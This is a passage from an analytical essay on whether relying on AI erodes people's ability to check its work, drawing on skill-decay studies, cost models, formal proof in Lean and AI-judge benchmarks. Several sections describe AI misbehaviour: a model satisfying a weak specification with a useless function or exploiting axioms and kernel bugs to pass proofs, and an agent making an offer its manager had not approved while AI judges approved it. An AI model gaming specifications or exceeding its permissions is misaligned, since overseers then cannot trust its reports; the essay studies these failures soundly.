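The most direct test of premise 3 would give professionals a set of AI outputs with known errors, let them work with AI for a year, and then test them again alongside similar people who had worked without it. None of these studies did this. Until one does, the case for the premise depends on assuming that people who get worse at doing a task, or never learn it, also get worse at checking it. This assumption is reasonable for open-ended checks, which need much of the same knowledge as the task, but much weaker for bounded checks. An accountant who has forgotten how to set up a depreciation schedule can still add up its yearly amounts and see whether they match the total.

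Even the colonoscopy studies measured only part of the skill. They counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one precancerous growth (adenoma), so finding one of four counted the same as finding all four. They also didn't test whether doctors became worse at rejecting the AI's false alarms.

### Whether people notice that they are losing skill

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* that neither workers nor managers may notice when skills erode. A lawyer whose skill is fading may therefore not know to practise more or ask a colleague to check a memo. In their model, people become complacent as they rely more on automation. They then pay less attention to what the system is doing, maintaining their own competence and judging the system's output, and their skills erode. Because the model comes from a case study, it offers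 an explanation of how skills could erode unnoticed but doesn't show how often this happens.

In Rani and colleagues' study, some people may have mistaken agreement with the AI for learning. Eighteen of the 67 participants at first doubted that the AI was teaching them anything but later believed it was, although the group as a whole was no better at judging news without it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more realistic. Those who had used AI reported learning less than the others reported, and some wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

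In a 2026 survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64 percent of the software practitioners surveyed named skill degradation as a problem, and 90 percent said they always or often verified AI-written code. These answers describe people's concerns and reported habits but don't measure their skill. One developer interviewed for the software study had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology, and could check that it behaved correctly but couldn't check the underlying code.

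Hümmer and colleagues also relied on self-reports about verification. Participants were less confident that they could verify answers to harder problems, but this may have been good judgment, since they also got more of those problems wrong. Over three surveys in six months, the share who used AI every day rose from 52 to 96 percent. But the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, not all of them the same people, and no comparison group, so changes between surveys are weak evidence about the effects of AI.

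People may keep relying on AI even when they know it weakens their understanding. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study recognized that they understood their code less well after using the agent, but they still preferred it because it was quick and easy to use.

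## Whether more reliable AI removes the problem

One objection is that AI systems keep improving, and once they are as reliable as calculators, people can stop checking them. Those who raise this objection accept premise 3, that relying on the tool erodes skill, but predict that premise 1, that the output errs often enough to need checking, will become false. For example, the partner who has spent years approving AI-drafted memos may no longer be able to spot a missing argument, but this loss may not matter if the AI has stopped leaving arguments out.

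### How reliable is reliable enough

The AI doesn't have to be perfect to remove the problem. In the law firm's original figures, 2 percent of memos contain a serious error and a skilled lawyer catches 80 percent of those, so 0.4 percent of memos reach clients with a serious error. If the AI's own error rate fell below 0.4 percent, clients would be safer with no check at all than they used to be with the skilled lawyer. In general, if the old error rate was *p* and the lawyer caught a fraction *d* of the errors, the new error rate has to be below *p* × (1 − *d*). The error rate would have to fall more than fivefold if the lawyer caught 80 percent of errors, and more than a hundredfold if the lawyer caught 99 percent.

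The firm has a reason to stop checking sooner than that. If a check costs $40 and a missed error costs $5,000, the skilled lawyer's check saves money only while more than 1 percent of memos are wrong.

| AI's error rate | Does checking pay? | Bad memos that reach clients | Average cost per memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | 0.4% | $60 |
| 1.1% | Yes | 0.22% | $51 |
| 0.9% | No | 0.9% | $45 |
| 0.4% | No | 0.4% | $20 |
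| 0.1% | No | 0.1% | $5 |

While the AI's error rate is between 1 and 0.4 percent, clients receive more bad memos than they did when the AI was worse. The firm's costs fall the whole time, so its accounts won't show a problem. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) similarly argues that a more capable AI doesn't always improve the quality of individual workers' work, because it can lead them to delegate without enough checking.

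If the AI keeps improving, this period will pass. But the lawyer may lose skill in the meantime, which makes it hard to resume human checking. Suppose a change in the law makes the AI less reliable again. A lawyer who still caught 80 percent of errors would be worth bringing back once the error rate rose above 1 percent. If the lawyer now catches only 30 percent, checking isn't worthwhile until the rate reaches about 2.7 percent.

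### Whether harder tasks keep the problem alive

In the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, business professors Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky discuss *Use It or Slowly Lose It*, their working paper with James Siderius. Taylor responds to the objection that more reliable AI will remove the problem. He says that people apply AI to harder tasks as it improves, so it will always struggle with some of them. Shumsky recalls that an AI gave him a perfect mathematical proof and then, a few minutes later, produced "complete garbage" on a different problem.

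Taylor is probably right that people will keep giving AI work it can't do reliably, as they already do with long software tasks. But this doesn't show that losing skill at the easier tasks does any harm. If an AI gets nearly every textbook probability exercise right, someone who can no longer do those exercises loses little by being unable to check its answers.

The reply is much stronger if people need to do the easier work to learn how to check the harder work. A lawyer may learn to judge a complicated merger agreement partly by drafting simple leases. If so, an AI that drafted leases perfectly could still leave the firm with no one able to check its merger agreements. Schools dealt with a similar problem by continuing to teach arithmetic after calculators could do it perfectly. How far legal or programming skills build on each other this way is an empirical question, and the answer probably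 differs between fields.

### How a better checker can leave people less skilled

People may still need their skill when an AI that is reliable on average is unavailable or meets an unfamiliar case. Gan and Gan study this with a mathematical model of an organization whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Their model considers improvements to the checker, not to the system that produces the work.

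The model measures how well someone detects errors with a number called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The lawyer who caught 7 of 10 wrong memos and sent back 9 of 90 good ones has a d′ of z(70%) − z(10%), which is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8. If the lawyer becomes more lenient, catching only 5 of the 10 wrong memos but sending back just 3 good ones, d′ is still about 1.8. It falls to about 1.3 if the lawyer catches 5 but still sends back 9.

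When two sources of evidence are independent, their squared d′ values add up. In the model, therefore,

total d′² = baseline + human skill + automated checker.

The baseline of 0.25 represents what people can detect without specialist training, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Under these assumptions, one can calculate the effect of raising human skill from 1 to 2 units.

| Automated checker | Errors detected with skill of 1 | Errors detected with skill of 2 | Gain |
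|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 44% | 14 points |
| Weak (d′² of 2.25) | 59% | 68% | 9 points |
| Strong (d′² of 16) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 points |

With the strong checker, the additional skill prevents almost no errors, because there are hardly any left to catch. But keeping the skill is still expensive, because staff must do some work by hand instead of giving it to the AI, or spend time in training. An organization that wants to minimize the total cost of errors and maintaining skill will therefore keep less skill when its checker is better.

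Gan and Gan simulate three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. The checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods, and staff lose 15 percent of their skill per period unless practice or training replaces it. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | At start of outage | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
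|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker gives up routine practice completely and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organization's staff detect 21.5 percent of errors, not much better than the 12.6 percent untrained people would. They start rebuilding their skill at once, and after ten periods the gap between them and staff who had worked with the weakest checker shrinks from 53.5 points to about 6.

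The organizations in the simulation foresee the loss of skill and pay the full cost of every missed error. They still let the skill decline because maintaining it would cost more than the errors it would prevent.

These percentages come from a simulation, not a real organization. Gan and Gan chose the rates of skill loss, outages and costs as an illustration, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The simulation is useful for showing that better checking can leave people less prepared for an outage. An organization would have to measure its own numbers to find out how much less prepared.

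### Why the stronger checker is still better on average

During outages, the organization with the strongest checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest. But it does so much better the rest of the time that it misses fewer errors overall, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent over a long history that includes outages.

This comparison assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker is working, but the same software update could disable the checker and introduce new errors. If neither organization changed its training, errors would have to be about 2.7 times as common during outages for the weakest checker to do better overall. An average also treats all errors as equally harmful, while a hospital may reasonably care more about avoiding one disastrous week than about the yearly total.

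An organization that cares about the worst week can still use the strongest checker. Gan and Gan calculate the cost of keeping enough human skill to detect at least half of all errors during any outage. With the two weaker checkers, this requirement adds nothing, because the organization already keeps that much skill. With the strongest, it raises total costs by about 15 percent, from 0.701 to 0.807 in the model's units, which is still well below the 1.203 for the intermediate checker. In this example, though, an organization that minimizes its average costs won't keep that much skill if it uses the strongest checker.

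Organizations that bear only part of the harm from their mistakes keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organization that bears 30 percent of the harm keeps 0.57 units of skill, compared with 2.46 for one that bears all of it. At the start of an outage, the first detects 23 percent of errors and the second detects 50 percent.

The same calculation shows what happens if the AI that produces the work improves instead of the checker. An organization that bears all the harm but has 70 percent fewer errors faces the same expected loss, so it also keeps 0.57 units of skill. Its staff become much worse at detecting errors, and at the start of an outage, the worst moment, they miss 77 percent of them. But the AI now makes 30 errors where it used to make 100, so about 23 get through, compared with 50 before. This is the best case for the reliability objection, because errors the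 AI no longer makes can't get through even when the checker is down.

A better checker doesn't always make human skill less valuable. Some tools produce evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, skill and the checker can also reinforce each other if the organization tolerates very few false alarms (below about 2.3 percent) and detects less than half of its errors. A little more evidence from either source then makes a suspicious case much more likely to cross the reporting threshold.

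### The skill needed before training can help

Retraining an organization's staff once the AI fails doesn't protect the decisions they have to make before the training takes effect.

Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to detect enough errors, lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after an outage begins. If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, so they are below the required level for three of the four decisions. To still be at 1 for the fourth decision, they have to start at

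1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

They therefore need about 37 percent more skill than the task requires. This reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took ten periods to help, they would have to start at 1 / 0.9⁹, or about 2.6 times the required skill.

The organization can manage with a smaller human reserve if trainees are already due to finish training, if it can hire experts quickly, or if doing the checks by hand during the outage keeps people in practice. Gan and Gan also point out that it may need no human reserve if a second automated checker is good enough or if the work can safely wait. A law firm whose AI is down for an afternoon can usually finish the memo the next morning, but a hospital can't always postpone reading a scan.

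### Whether rarer failures make skill harder to keep

Reliable AI may also make practice less effective. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that decides how much of a worker's job to leave to an AI that usually does it better. When the AI fails, the worker has to do the job alone. In their model, the share of the work that a person has to stay involved in just to keep their skill constant is

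γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn by being involved, and γ is how fast they lose skill when they leave the work to the AI. With the values used in two of the paper's examples (φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3), the share is 67 percent if the AI fails 30 percent of the time, 86 percent if it fails 10 percent of the time, and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula with different assumed rates and gets 75 percent for software development and 92 percent for radiology.

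These figures suggest that people would have to do almost everything themselves to keep their skill alongside a very reliable AI. But the formula assumes that people working with an AI get useful practice only when it fails. If they learned just as much from working closely with an AI that functions properly, the same values would put the share they had to do themselves at 37.5 percent, whatever the failure rate. The experiments in which people learned from an AI's explanations, and lost little or nothing by using it, make this plausible for at least some kinds of work.

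Singh and colleagues also find that the firm has less reason to preserve skill as the AI becomes more reliable, because it will need the worker less often. A skill that is expensive to keep and rarely needed may not be worth keeping. Their conclusion applies most directly to failures that everyone can see, such as an outage or a case the AI can't handle, and less directly to silent errors, which the worker has to notice before taking over.

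### How AI can raise output and then lower it

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask whether a worker who uses AI for years ends up producing more or less than before. Their model is about output in general, not just checking. In its simplest version,

output = S + αu − γu²,

where S is the worker's skill, u is the share of the work given to the AI, and α is the AI's contribution, which doesn't depend on the worker's skill. Here γ stands for how much less the AI adds as people give it less suitable tasks. Over time, skill settles at 1 − u of the worker's full potential, so someone who gives half of the work to the AI eventually keeps half of their skill.

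In one example, a fully skilled worker has an output of 1, the AI has α = 0.9, and the other quantities have the values used in the paper's main map of outcomes. Someone who discounts future output by 10 percent a year does best by giving the AI half of the work. Output immediately jumps to 1.41, then declines as the worker's skill fades, drops below 1 after about six years and settles at 0.91. Using the AI is still rational because the early gains outweigh the later losses.

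A better AI changes the outcome.

| AI's contribution (α) | Best choice | Long-run output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.75 | Don't use it | Unchanged |
| 0.75 to 1.05 | Give it part of the work | Lower than without AI |
| 1.05 to 1.15 | Give it all the work | Lower than without AI |
| Above 1.15 | Give it all the work | Higher than without AI |

The last row shows the calculator outcome, where the worker's skill has fallen to zero but the AI produces more than the worker ever did. Caosun and Aral give data entry and standard letters as examples, and expect more work to fall into this group as AI improves.

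The "augmentation trap" is a narrower problem, in which the worker is worse off over a whole career than if AI had never arrived. In this model, workers who choose how much to use AI can't fall into the trap, because they could always have chosen not to use it. The trap appears when somebody else decides. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years has the worker give 26 percent of the work to the AI, while a worker with a ten-year career ahead would choose 14 percent. The manager gets most of the early gains, while the loss of skill affects the rest of the worker's career.

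In the model, the same AI may also affect the partner and the junior lawyer very differently. If it adds much more to a beginner's work than to an expert's, beginners may delegate all their work to it and lose what little skill they have, while experts use it sparingly and keep improving.

These results all assume that using AI always takes away practice and never teaches anything. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this limit, which matters because some experiments on learning found the opposite. The model also counts errors only through their effect on output. A firm in the last row of the table could produce far more memos than before and still send out some that nobody can recognize as wrong.

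### Whether mostly reliable AI is the worst kind

According to Shumsky, AI causes the most trouble when it is generally reliable but inconsistent. People know they have to check an AI that is predictably bad, and they can safely stop checking one that is perfect. With an AI in between, workers are tempted to pass its output along unchecked, because checking takes effort and they don't bear all the consequences of a mistake. Their employer has to pay them more to stay careful, so a better AI can reduce the employer's profits.

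Bonuses for accurate work become a more expensive way to keep people checking as AI improves. Suppose a lawyer receives a bonus for every memo that turns out to be correct. If 2 percent of memos are wrong and the lawyer can catch 80 percent of the errors, checking raises the chance of getting the bonus by 1.6 percentage points. The bonus would have to be $2,500 a memo to justify $40 worth of effort. If only 0.2 percent of memos were wrong, it would have to be $25,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. No sensible firm would pay such a bonus, so firms would have to reward checking in some other way or accept that people will stop.

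*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that whether a better AI improves the joint result depends on how workers misjudge its ability and how much effort they then put in. A lawyer who thinks the AI gets one memo in a thousand wrong, when it gets one in fifty wrong, will stop checking far too early.

Singh and colleagues argue that when workers can change employers, firms compete for them by offering jobs that build skill, and workers may be most involved in their work when the AI is neither very good nor very bad. In the paper's example, involvement peaks when the AI fails about half the time and declines as failures become occasional. Professors at the Tuck School of Business worry about the same decline. The two conclusions about AI of middling reliability seem opposed because "middling" refers to a different failure rate in each.

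Whether there is a worst range of reliability also depends on what one measures. In the law firm's figures, the number of bad memos that reach clients jumps when the firm stops checking, but its costs keep falling. In Caosun and Aral's model, long-run output is lowest when the AI is good enough to use heavily but not good enough to replace a skilled worker. In Gan and Gan's model, each improvement in the checker raises average performance but lowers readiness for an outage.

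All of these are mathematical models, and their predictions follow from what their designers assumed about workers and firms. In the visual-search experiments, people missed fewer targets in total when targets were rare, which is some evidence that inattention alone often won't cancel out the benefit of a more reliable AI. A larger danger is that people stop checking altogether while errors are still common enough to matter.

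### When people could safely stop checking

People could rely on an AI for a given task without checking its work, as they do with a calculator, once it made fewer errors than a skilled checker used to miss, provided those errors weren't much more harmful than the old ones. An AI that makes a fifth as many mistakes on leases is no improvement if each mistake costs ten times as much.

People who give up a skill to AI would need a way to cope when the AI is unavailable or a case is unlike those it has handled before. For a lease memo, they could simply wait a day or send an unusual lease to a specialist. But someone has to recognize that the lease is unusual, a problem calculator users never face because a calculator's job doesn't change. Finally, the skill they give up must not be one they need for checking harder work.

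Data entry and textbook exercises may already meet these conditions, if schools still teach the exercises to people who will need them later. Open-ended legal, medical and research work doesn't meet the conditions yet.

Confirming that an AI has become reliable enough is also much harder than it was for a calculator. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 250 AI-drafted memos contain a serious error, a firm's lawyers would need to check about 750 randomly chosen memos and find no serious errors. If they miss a fifth of the errors, they would need to check about 940. The firm would have to repeat the test when the AI or the law changed, so it would still need some lawyers who could recognize a bad memo, even if the test showed that the others no longer had to.

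## Checking by tests and formal proof

People who have lost the skill to check an AI's work may not need that skill if something else can check it. Premise 4 is that nothing else can. Software tests and formal proofs are the strongest evidence against this premise because, once someone has set them up, a computer can run them without any human judgment.

### What a test shows

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. Tests take little effort and anyone can repeat them, but they cover only the inputs tried. Keles (2026) writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that testing supports claims that something exists, such as an input that makes the program fail, while a proof supports claims about all inputs.

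Trying every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Random tests can miss a rare fault. To have a 95 percent chance of finding the Pentium bug, which by Intel's figure gave one wrong answer in 8.77 billion divisions, a tester would have needed about 26 billion random divisions.

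Testers do better by choosing inputs that are likely to cause trouble, but they can still miss the input that would reveal the error, as with the billing program that ignored refunds.

### How a proof checker works

For a formal proof, someone writes a claim in a language in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A person or an AI then writes a proof in the same language, and a proof checker such as Lean or Rocq confirms each step. This is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

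`theorem double_even (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ 2 * n := ⟨n, rfl⟩`

The part before `:=` is the statement that 2 divides 2 × n for every natural number n, and the part after it is the proof. Lean defines "2 divides m" to mean that there is a number c such that m = 2 × c. The proof uses n as c, and `rfl` (short for reflexivity) tells Lean to check that the two sides of the resulting equation are the same. Lean gets 2 × n = 2 × n and accepts the proof. If the proof had used n + 1 instead, Lean would have got 2 × n = 2 × (n + 1) and rejected the proof. The check doesn't depend on a particular value of n, so it confirms the statement for every n.

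Long proofs break down into steps about as simple as this one, and a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks every step, so it no longer matters how reliable the proof's author is. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If a model writes an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again.

Lean can still accept a worthless proof. It lets users declare an axiom, which, as the Ethereum Foundation explains, the kernel accepts without proof. An AI could "prove" anything by declaring it an axiom, so a careful reader checks which axioms a proof depends on. The kernel could also contain a bug. According to Keles, people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that an AI has exploited one. But the kernel is one small program that every proof relies on, so it is much easier to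 examine than millions of separate proofs.

### What machines had proved by late 2026

Until recently, formal proof was too expensive for almost all software. The best-known program to be proved correct is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers finished the proof in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving the 8,700-line program correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

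In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that such work no longer takes years of expert effort. The proofs cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they show that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

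The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. The project automatically turned each test into a claim about all inputs up to the limit, which Claude then had to prove, so nobody had to write a new specification for each library. A Russian-language news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs the fuzz tests had missed.

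The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the progress, because the seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, and most of these proofs establish much less. An image-decoding library could return a blank image every time and never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses faults of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, and notes that they rarely cause failures that automated tools detect.

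The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of Linux and RISC-V, a type of processor, and they don't cover hardware faults or programs that do several things at once. RISC-V is much less common than the x86 processors in most personal computers. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a similar proof for an entire x86 program, which frontier models had written with guidance from human experts.

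Some of the October results went further than ruling out crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of how Python behaves. A proof can't show that such a description is accurate, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results agreed 99.95 percent of the time, and the differences were known special cases.

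### Proofs too long to read

When a computer checks a mathematical proof, a person may have little left to check. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. The proof is 13 million lines long, so someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 15 months to read it all.

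Lean confirmed the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement is the same as the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. A person can check whether Claude proved the right theorem without reading the proof, because the statement fits on a line or two.

Human checking of the original proof was much slower. Andrew Wiles presented it in 1993. Two months into an intensive review by several mathematicians, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it.

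Claude was following a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so it was checking known mathematics, unlike the recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. But the method works as well for new results, and Anthropic reports that Claude has written many of its own recent proofs in Lean as well as in ordinary form. Formal checking is also getting cheaper. In a smaller experiment, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to produce a checked proof of Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

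For theorems like these, premise 4 is false. A student who could never follow Wiles's argument can rely on Lean to check it. The student still has to understand the statement, which is easy for Fermat's theorem but can take years of study in fields where the definitions are difficult.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what the user wanted. Suppose someone asks an AI to write a function that sorts a list of numbers and to prove that it works. The specification requires only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. The AI writes a function that ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets the specification because it contains no numbers to be out of order.

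If a specification for sorting numbers requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list contains no two numbers that could be in the wrong order. The proof that the function meets the specification is valid, and the checker accepts it. Adding requirements rules out the empty list but lets other wrong functions through.

| Specification | A wrong function that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
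|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Returns an empty list | (nothing) |
| It is also as long as the input | Returns only zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | Repeats the smallest number | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | None | |

The last specification allows only one output, 1, 3, 3. Writing it required someone who could imagine how a wrong function might still meet a specification, much as a good tester imagines how a program might fail. Yet a single test would have exposed all three wrong functions, because anyone can see that 3, 1, 3 should become 1, 3, 3. Tests are useful even when software has a proof, because the tester can compare the result with what they want.

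Even a specification that is right for numbers may be wrong for a particular job. A shop that sorts its payments by date may need payments from the same day to stay in the order they arrived. The last specification in the table allows the program to change that order.

### When an AI writes the specification

People could also ask the AI to write the specification, but then they would need a way to check it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how badly this can go wrong in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they benefit if experts are still needed, but their examples are easy to check.

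In one case, researchers gave a model a deliberately false piece of reasoning to translate into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The model's translation made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. In logic, an "if" statement with an impossible condition counts as true whatever follows it, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed would conclude the reasoning was sound.

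The translation looks harmless unless the reader notices what one symbol implies. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5 percent of the agent's statements as well formed, but only 60.5 percent meant the same as the original. So nearly a third of the statements Lean accepted had errors that it couldn't detect.

Another problem with software is that a proof may concern a simplified model of the program and not the program itself. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of part of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the research paper that Etcd's method comes from. This description passed every automatic check but had little to do with how Etcd works. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for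 correct syntax but about 46 percent for matching the real code. Proving things about the compiled program itself, as the Anthropic and Theorem project did, avoids this particular problem.

Keles would therefore like people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead list which properties someone has proved and what the proof assumes. Users could once assume that a verified program's specification was reasonably good, because experts had spent years on the work and other experts had reviewed it. Now that AI can produce proofs in bulk, the word "verified" is much weaker evidence that a competent person has looked at the specification.

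### Students proving programs correct

*Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (Carreira, Silva and colleagues, 2025) tested how people do this work with a model's help. Fourteen master's students at the University of Porto used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks code against its specification. Each student had up to 30 minutes for each of two problems, one with GPT-4.1 and one without. In the first part of each problem, students wrote code to meet a given specification. In the second, they wrote both the specification and the code from a description in ordinary language.

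| Average grade out of 20 | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for a given specification | 19.52 | 9.90 |
| Specification and code | 15.26 | 8.82 |
| Overall | 17.39 | 9.36 |

All 14 students passed with the model, but only 5 passed without it. The model helped most when someone else had written the specification. In the second part, the students who used it scored almost three points lower on their specifications than on their code. Carreira and colleagues suggest that models were trained on far more code than specifications, and recommend that companies concentrate human effort on specifications. They also cite an earlier experiment with a different formal language, where access to ChatGPT didn't improve students' specifications.

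Dafny's verifier made some students' trust in the model more reasonable. One trusted it because Dafny made it easy to tell whether a suggestion was correct. This holds for code written to a given specification, but if the model also wrote the specification, Dafny could confirm only that the code matched it. One student didn't recognize that the model's solution was correct and told the model to change it.

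The experiment is small and the model is old, so a current model would probably do much better at both parts. The grades measure what the students and the model produced together, not whether the students could spot a bad specification. The results offer faint support for premise 3. Four of the seven students who seldom used AI for Dafny passed without it, compared with one of the seven who used it most or all of the time. With so few students, this difference could easily be chance, and students who find Dafny hard have more reason to use AI.

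### What the person still has to know

With formal proof, a checker needs to understand a program's specification rather than its code. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, observes that programmers who use AI agents understand their programs less well and so need some other assurance that the code is correct. A proof that the code meets a short specification can provide it. For example, someone who knows the rule about century years but has forgotten how to program could check the specification of a leap-year function, and a proof would then show that the code meets it for every year.

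Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction its system accepts will be able to pay its fees when the system carries it out. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company now thinks AI agents could do more than 95 percent of that work. The rest is mainly choosing the property to prove, which depends on knowing how people might misuse the system.

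The formal version of such a property is harder to read than the plain one. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that most software developers have never learned the logic needed to guide its verifier. Lawyers and doctors are even less likely to have learned it, so they would have to rely on someone who understands both the formal statement and the subject matter, or on an AI's translation of the statement back into English.

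### How much work people can specify

Specifications work best where people already agree on exactly what counts as correct, as they do in much of mathematics and in parts of software with precise standards, such as compression and encryption. An existing program can also serve as the specification for a new version of itself. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a similar tool for formal mathematics, which works out from the original text what any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. AI models translated 97 percent of a textbook's 1,276 statements on their own, and nobody had to write a specification for any of them. However, a perfect translation also preserves the original's mistakes.

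Software becomes harder to specify the closer it gets to its users. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can state precisely what an engine should do, but they have no formula for a comfortable seat.

A computer could check only a few parts of legal work. Suppose a lease lets the tenant leave on 1 March after giving six months' written notice, and the tenant sent an email on 20 August. A program can confirm that the email was early enough, but whether an email counts as written notice depends on the wording of the lease and on how courts have read similar wording. A lawyer could add "email counts as written notice" to the specification, and the program would then certify that the tenant may leave, even if the lawyer was wrong about emails.

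Tests of medical summaries have the same limits, because someone has to decide which omissions would be dangerous. Premise 4 is therefore false for much of mathematics and a growing part of software. In most legal, medical and research work, though, tests and proofs can check only small parts.

Some specifications also take too much work to be worth writing. The specification of division is useful to everyone who uses a calculator, and the zlib standard is useful for every program that reads the format. A specification for one client's lease memo would take about as much legal knowledge to write as the memo itself, and the next client would need a new one.

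## Using AI to check AI

A second AI system can read a lease memo or a medical summary and report what seems wrong, without the exact specification that a proof checker needs. If its reports are reliable enough, premise 4 (that nothing else can do the checking) is also false for these outputs.

### A second model as judge

In the simplest method, a user gives a model one answer, or two competing ones, and asks for a verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as judges in spring 2026. On 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, matching the answer key 96 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 81 percent and the weakest model 65 percent. Guessing between two answers would get about half right. The best judges agreed with human experts' preferences only about 85 percent of the time.

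Asking an AI judge the same question again is a poor test of its accuracy. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost the same verdicts every time, but it favored answers in one position on the page. It saw every pair of answers in both orders and still picked that position about 69 percent of the time.

AI judges do much better when someone has already worked out what to look for. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and several models scored legal research answers against a list of requirements. GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of 5.6 percent and a false-negative rate of 7.0 percent against the attorneys' majority verdict, and it agreed with that verdict about as well as the individual attorneys did. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90 to 93 percent of answers to factual questions.

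*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges with and without a list of specific checks. In the benchmark, an AI agent spends a simulated workday in an office job, and a judge model grades it using checks that people have reviewed. One check is that the agent mustn't offer an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager agrees. With the checks, the judge reached the same verdict as two human reviewers on 94.7 percent of 150 workdays. The researchers also asked five models, without the checks, whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the workdays that had failed.

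In the advertiser task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made the unapproved offer on two of its three workdays. The five models read each of these workdays three times and approved the work all 30 times. In 19 of the 30 explanations, they described the offer and called it right, so they had noticed it but hadn't recognized it as a mistake. The list of checks that people supplied had turned an open-ended judgment into something close to a bounded one.

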